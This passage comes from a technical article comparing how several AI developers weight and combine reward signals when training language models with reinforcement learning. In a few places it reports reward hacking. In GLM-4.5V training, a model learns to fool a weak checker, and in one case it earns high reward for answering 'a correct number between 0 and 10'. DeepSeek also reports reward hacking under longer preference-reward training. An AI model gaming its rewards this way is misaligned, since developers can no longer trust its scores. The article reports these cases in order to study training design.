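The rule can also prefer a response that is less safe and no more helpful, which a sum with positive weights never does. Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt both score 0.05 on helpfulness, and their safety scores are 0.14 and 0.16. The first gets a reward of 0.14 and the second, although safer, gets 0.05. This can happen only when both helpfulness scores are below 0.15, so it is probably rare.

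Before training, Meta converted the combined scores back to an unbounded scale and standardised them. It found this important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Without standardisation, a new reward model with more widely spread scores would have weakened the penalty's effect.

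### Plain sums in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used equal weights for accuracy and format in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and it kept adding rewards without coefficients when it trained the full DeepSeek-R1. The earlier model had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek introduced a language reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for the last stage of training as

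Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language

The first two terms apply to different prompts. Responses to mathematics, code and logic prompts receive rewards for accuracy and format, while responses to general prompts receive a reward model's score plus a format reward. DeepSeek also assigned each general prompt to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, so each response is scored on only one of the two. This resembles Meta's tags without the threshold, so a harmful answer to a prompt in the helpfulness set receives no safety penalty.

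The language reward has the same coefficient as the accuracy reward but usually much less influence. If half the responses to a mathematics prompt are correct, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the language reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the two are uncorrelated, language contributes only 1% of the variance of their sum. But in a group where every response is correct and well formatted, all of the variance in the total reward comes from the language reward.

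DeepSeek tested the language reward by leaving it out when training a 7B model. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on, whereas with the reward its language consistency stayed stable. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people find the output more readable. The experiment compared only coefficients of 0 and 1, so a smaller coefficient might have prevented the mixing while lowering coding scores less.

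### Chosen weights

For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI added a length reward to the correctness reward with a weighting parameter, but did not publish the parameter's value. The length reward compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives a length reward λ, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives the smaller of λ and 0. If correctness is worth 1 and the length reward has weight w, a correct response gets at least 1 − 0.5w in total and a wrong one at most 0, so correct responses always score higher when w is below 2. The short wrong answers that took over in Yuan and colleagues' experiment would have received no bonus for being short under this scheme.

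Moonshot also found that the length reward could slow down early training, so it began without the reward and added it later at a constant weight.

*ParaAgent* (2026), a research recipe for a 4B agent that can make several tool calls at once, reports all its reward weights. It normalises three reward components separately, as GDPO does, and weights them 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Separate normalisation makes the weights' effect easier to predict. If all three components vary within a group and are uncorrelated, their effective weights are proportional to the squares of the nominal ones, which gives 76%, 19% and 5%. The first component's nominal weight is 4 times the last one's, but its effective weight is 16 times as large.

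A weight can also be zero. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) trains an NVIDIA Nemotron model to write olympiad proofs. It largely follows DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design, but sets the weights to α = 1 and β = 0, which removes the reward for the model's analysis of its own work. Training on 9,597 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem in a batch, quickly improved both the training reward and the evaluation score. A model can evidently get better at proofs without the self-analysis reward, though this one might have improved more with it.

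Moonshot's later model Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator, splitting a task among several agents that work in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives its reward as

r = r_perf + λ_1 r_parallel + λ_2 r_finish

The first term rewards performance on the task. The other two reward parallel work and finishing, and Moonshot reduces both of their coefficients to zero during training. According to the survey, an untrained orchestrator rarely tries delegating, so it has few examples of delegation to learn from. Later in training, the same rewards would encourage it to create unnecessary agents.

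The influence of these auxiliary rewards may fall less gradually than their coefficients. If the algorithm normalises rewards as GRPO does, an auxiliary reward keeps its full influence in any group where no other reward varies, until its coefficient reaches zero. According to the survey, Moonshot has not disclosed enough about its optimiser, data and ablations for others to reproduce the method.

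### A different reward for each domain

Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, avoids adding most rewards together by giving each kind of task its own checker. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes this system for models that reason about images. A mathematics answer scores 0 or 1. A transcription of text in an image scores 1 minus its error rate, which is the number of character edits needed to correct it divided by the length of the transcription or the correct text, whichever is longer. For locating objects, the score is the share of boxes that overlap the right area closely enough.

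The balance between domains then depends on the training data. Z.ai mixes prompts from the domains in fixed proportions, which it chose after pilot runs that measured how hard each domain was and how much the model could still improve. Differences in scale between the checkers matter little, because GRPO normalises the rewards for each prompt separately. But a prompt contributes only if its responses earn different rewards. If two domains each supply half the prompts, and responses earn different rewards on 80% of the prompts in one domain but only 20% in the other, the first domain supplies 80% of the prompts that the model can learn from.

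In a pilot experiment, the model reached more than 90% accuracy on over half of all prompts within 200 steps. Z.ai therefore keeps adjusting how often it samples each difficulty level, favouring problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Like adaptive weights, this shifts training towards tasks where the model can still improve, but it does so by changing the mix of prompts.

Z.ai warns that combining format and correctness rewards, as DeepSeek did, may destabilise training if format errors are frequent. It recommends teaching the format fully in supervised fine-tuning. Z.ai also removes one incentive for brevity during training by ending reasoning that gets too long and making the model answer, so a long attempt can still earn the reward for a correct answer.

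Even when each prompt has only one reward, a bad reward can undermine a good one, because all the prompts update the same model. In one run, Z.ai combined a carefully tuned checker for science and mathematics with weak checkers for other image questions. The model learned to fool a weak checker. After step 150, its science and mathematics reward stopped rising and its scores on related benchmarks fell sharply. In other pilot runs, a model got a high reward for answering a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10".

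Z.ai trained a 9B model on four domains separately and then on all four together, using the same number of samples from each domain in both cases. Mixed training gave better results than training on any single domain for science and mathematics, charts and text recognition, and general image questions. It did not improve locating objects or operating graphical interfaces. The experiment tested only one set of proportions, so it supports mixing the domains but can't show which mixture is best.

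### Separate stages for separate rewards

Developers can also train on different rewards one after another. The final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek introduced the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Their weight was in effect zero for the first 1,300 steps. Training on a reward model for fewer steps limits how far the policy can move towards the reward model's errors, whereas a small weight under GRPO doesn't necessarily do so.

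*GLM-5* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. In the reasoning stage, every response earns a reward of 0 or 1, and Z.ai mixes mathematics, science, code and tool use in roughly equal proportions. The three objectives of the general stage are correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on the specific task. Z.ai scores them with a blend of rule checks, trained reward models and language-model judges. It calls correctness a prerequisite for the other two, but gives no weights or threshold that would enforce this.

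The stages also normalise rewards differently. The reasoning stage divides by the group's standard deviation, but the published objective for agent tasks only subtracts the mean. The scale of a reward therefore matters only for agent tasks.

With separate stages, rewards no longer compete within one update, but later training can undo what the model learned earlier. Z.ai reports that optimising for one objective after another can degrade earlier skills cumulatively. Its remedy is a final stage of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate other models. The teachers are the final versions from earlier stages, and the advantage of each token that the student writes is

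A = log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69, so the token becomes more likely. If the teacher's probability is 0.1 instead, the advantage is −1.10. Z.ai draws prompts from the earlier stages "in appropriate proportions", so the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each stage.

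### Merging specialist models

DeepSeek previously trained on several domains together in a mixed stage of reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced that stage with distillation. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists with a pipeline adapted from its earlier model DeepSeek-V3.2, using GRPO on the prompts and rewards of each domain. It then distilled more than ten of them into a single model by minimising

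L = Σ w_i KL(π ‖ π_i)

where π is the final model, π_i is specialist i, and w_i is its weight. DeepSeek describes such weights as typically reflecting the specialist's relative importance, but doesn't publish their values. It compares the models' full probability distributions over the next token. Looking only at the token that the student wrote, as Z.ai does, takes less computation, but DeepSeek found that it gives noisier updates and often makes training unstable.

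Distillation still requires choosing weights. If the weights add up to 1 and apply to every prompt, the policy that minimises L gives each response a probability proportional to the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of that specialist's weight. For example, if one specialist gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, equal weights produce a policy with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

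Xiong and Singh give the same formula for the optimal policy under a weighted sum of rewards. When the formula's conditions hold, distilling specialists with weights w_i gives the same policy as training on Σ w_i r_i. DeepSeek's specialists don't meet those conditions exactly, since each one first goes through its own fine-tuning.

In practice, the specialists may conflict much less than the formula suggests. DeepSeek intends the final model to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code, and its system sorts training samples by which specialist serves as the teacher. If each sample has only one teacher, the weights mostly determine how much each domain counts, as data proportions do in GLM-4.5V. The method can then reconcile different domains, but it doesn't specify how to balance correctness and length within a specialist's domain.

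DeepSeek trained specialists with different length penalties and context limits. The released models offer three levels of reasoning effort, so users can choose between shorter and longer reasoning. This follows older advice from multi-objective research to prepare several policies when users' priorities are unknown.

DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the loss of performance often seen with mixed training, but its description of the method includes no side-by-side test. In Z.ai's experiment on image tasks, however, mixing domains usually helped. Both may be right, because Z.ai combined four related visual domains, while DeepSeek combined more than ten specialists across much more varied work.

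### Published and unpublished weights

The recipes differ in how much they disclose about the balance between rewards.

| Recipe | Method | Published balance |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Threshold between two reward models | Threshold of 0.15 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Plain sum, with different rewards for different prompts | All coefficients equal to 1 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Weighted sum | Length formula, but not its weight |
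| *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* | One checker for each domain | Checkers, but not the data proportions |
| Kimi K2.5 | Weighted sum with fading terms | Auxiliary weights end at 0 |
| *GLM-5* | Separate stages, then distillation | Rough balance in the reasoning stage only |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Separate specialists, then distillation | Formula, but no weights |
| *ParaAgent* | Weighted sum after separate normalisation | 1, 0.5 and 0.25 |
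| *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* | Weighted sum | 1 and 0 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the reward formulas for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether they use equal weights. The two newest general-purpose recipes in the table, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, come from open-weight developers but give less detail about their reward weights than DeepSeek-R1 did.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and format, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model can therefore improve greatly with equal weights, at least when one reward is for correct answers and the other is for a simple format. DeepSeek reports no run with weights of 3:1, so we don't know how the model would have done with them.

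Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of reward weights. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5, for example, differ in size, data, starting model and algorithm, and any of these could have a larger effect than the weights. Z.ai also reports that in its early experiments, minor changes to the setup could substantially change how deeply a model reasoned or how it wrote.

The popularity of a method is weak evidence too, because developers borrow from one another. The olympiad recipe takes its reward design from DeepSeekMath-V2, and DeepSeek kept its GRPO settings for V4 close to those of its earlier models. Several recipes with the same formula may therefore come from one decision. Companies also have little reason to publish weights that failed. A developer may have chosen a weight of 0.5 after rejecting a dozen other settings, or because it is a round number, and the published formula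 would look the same in both cases.
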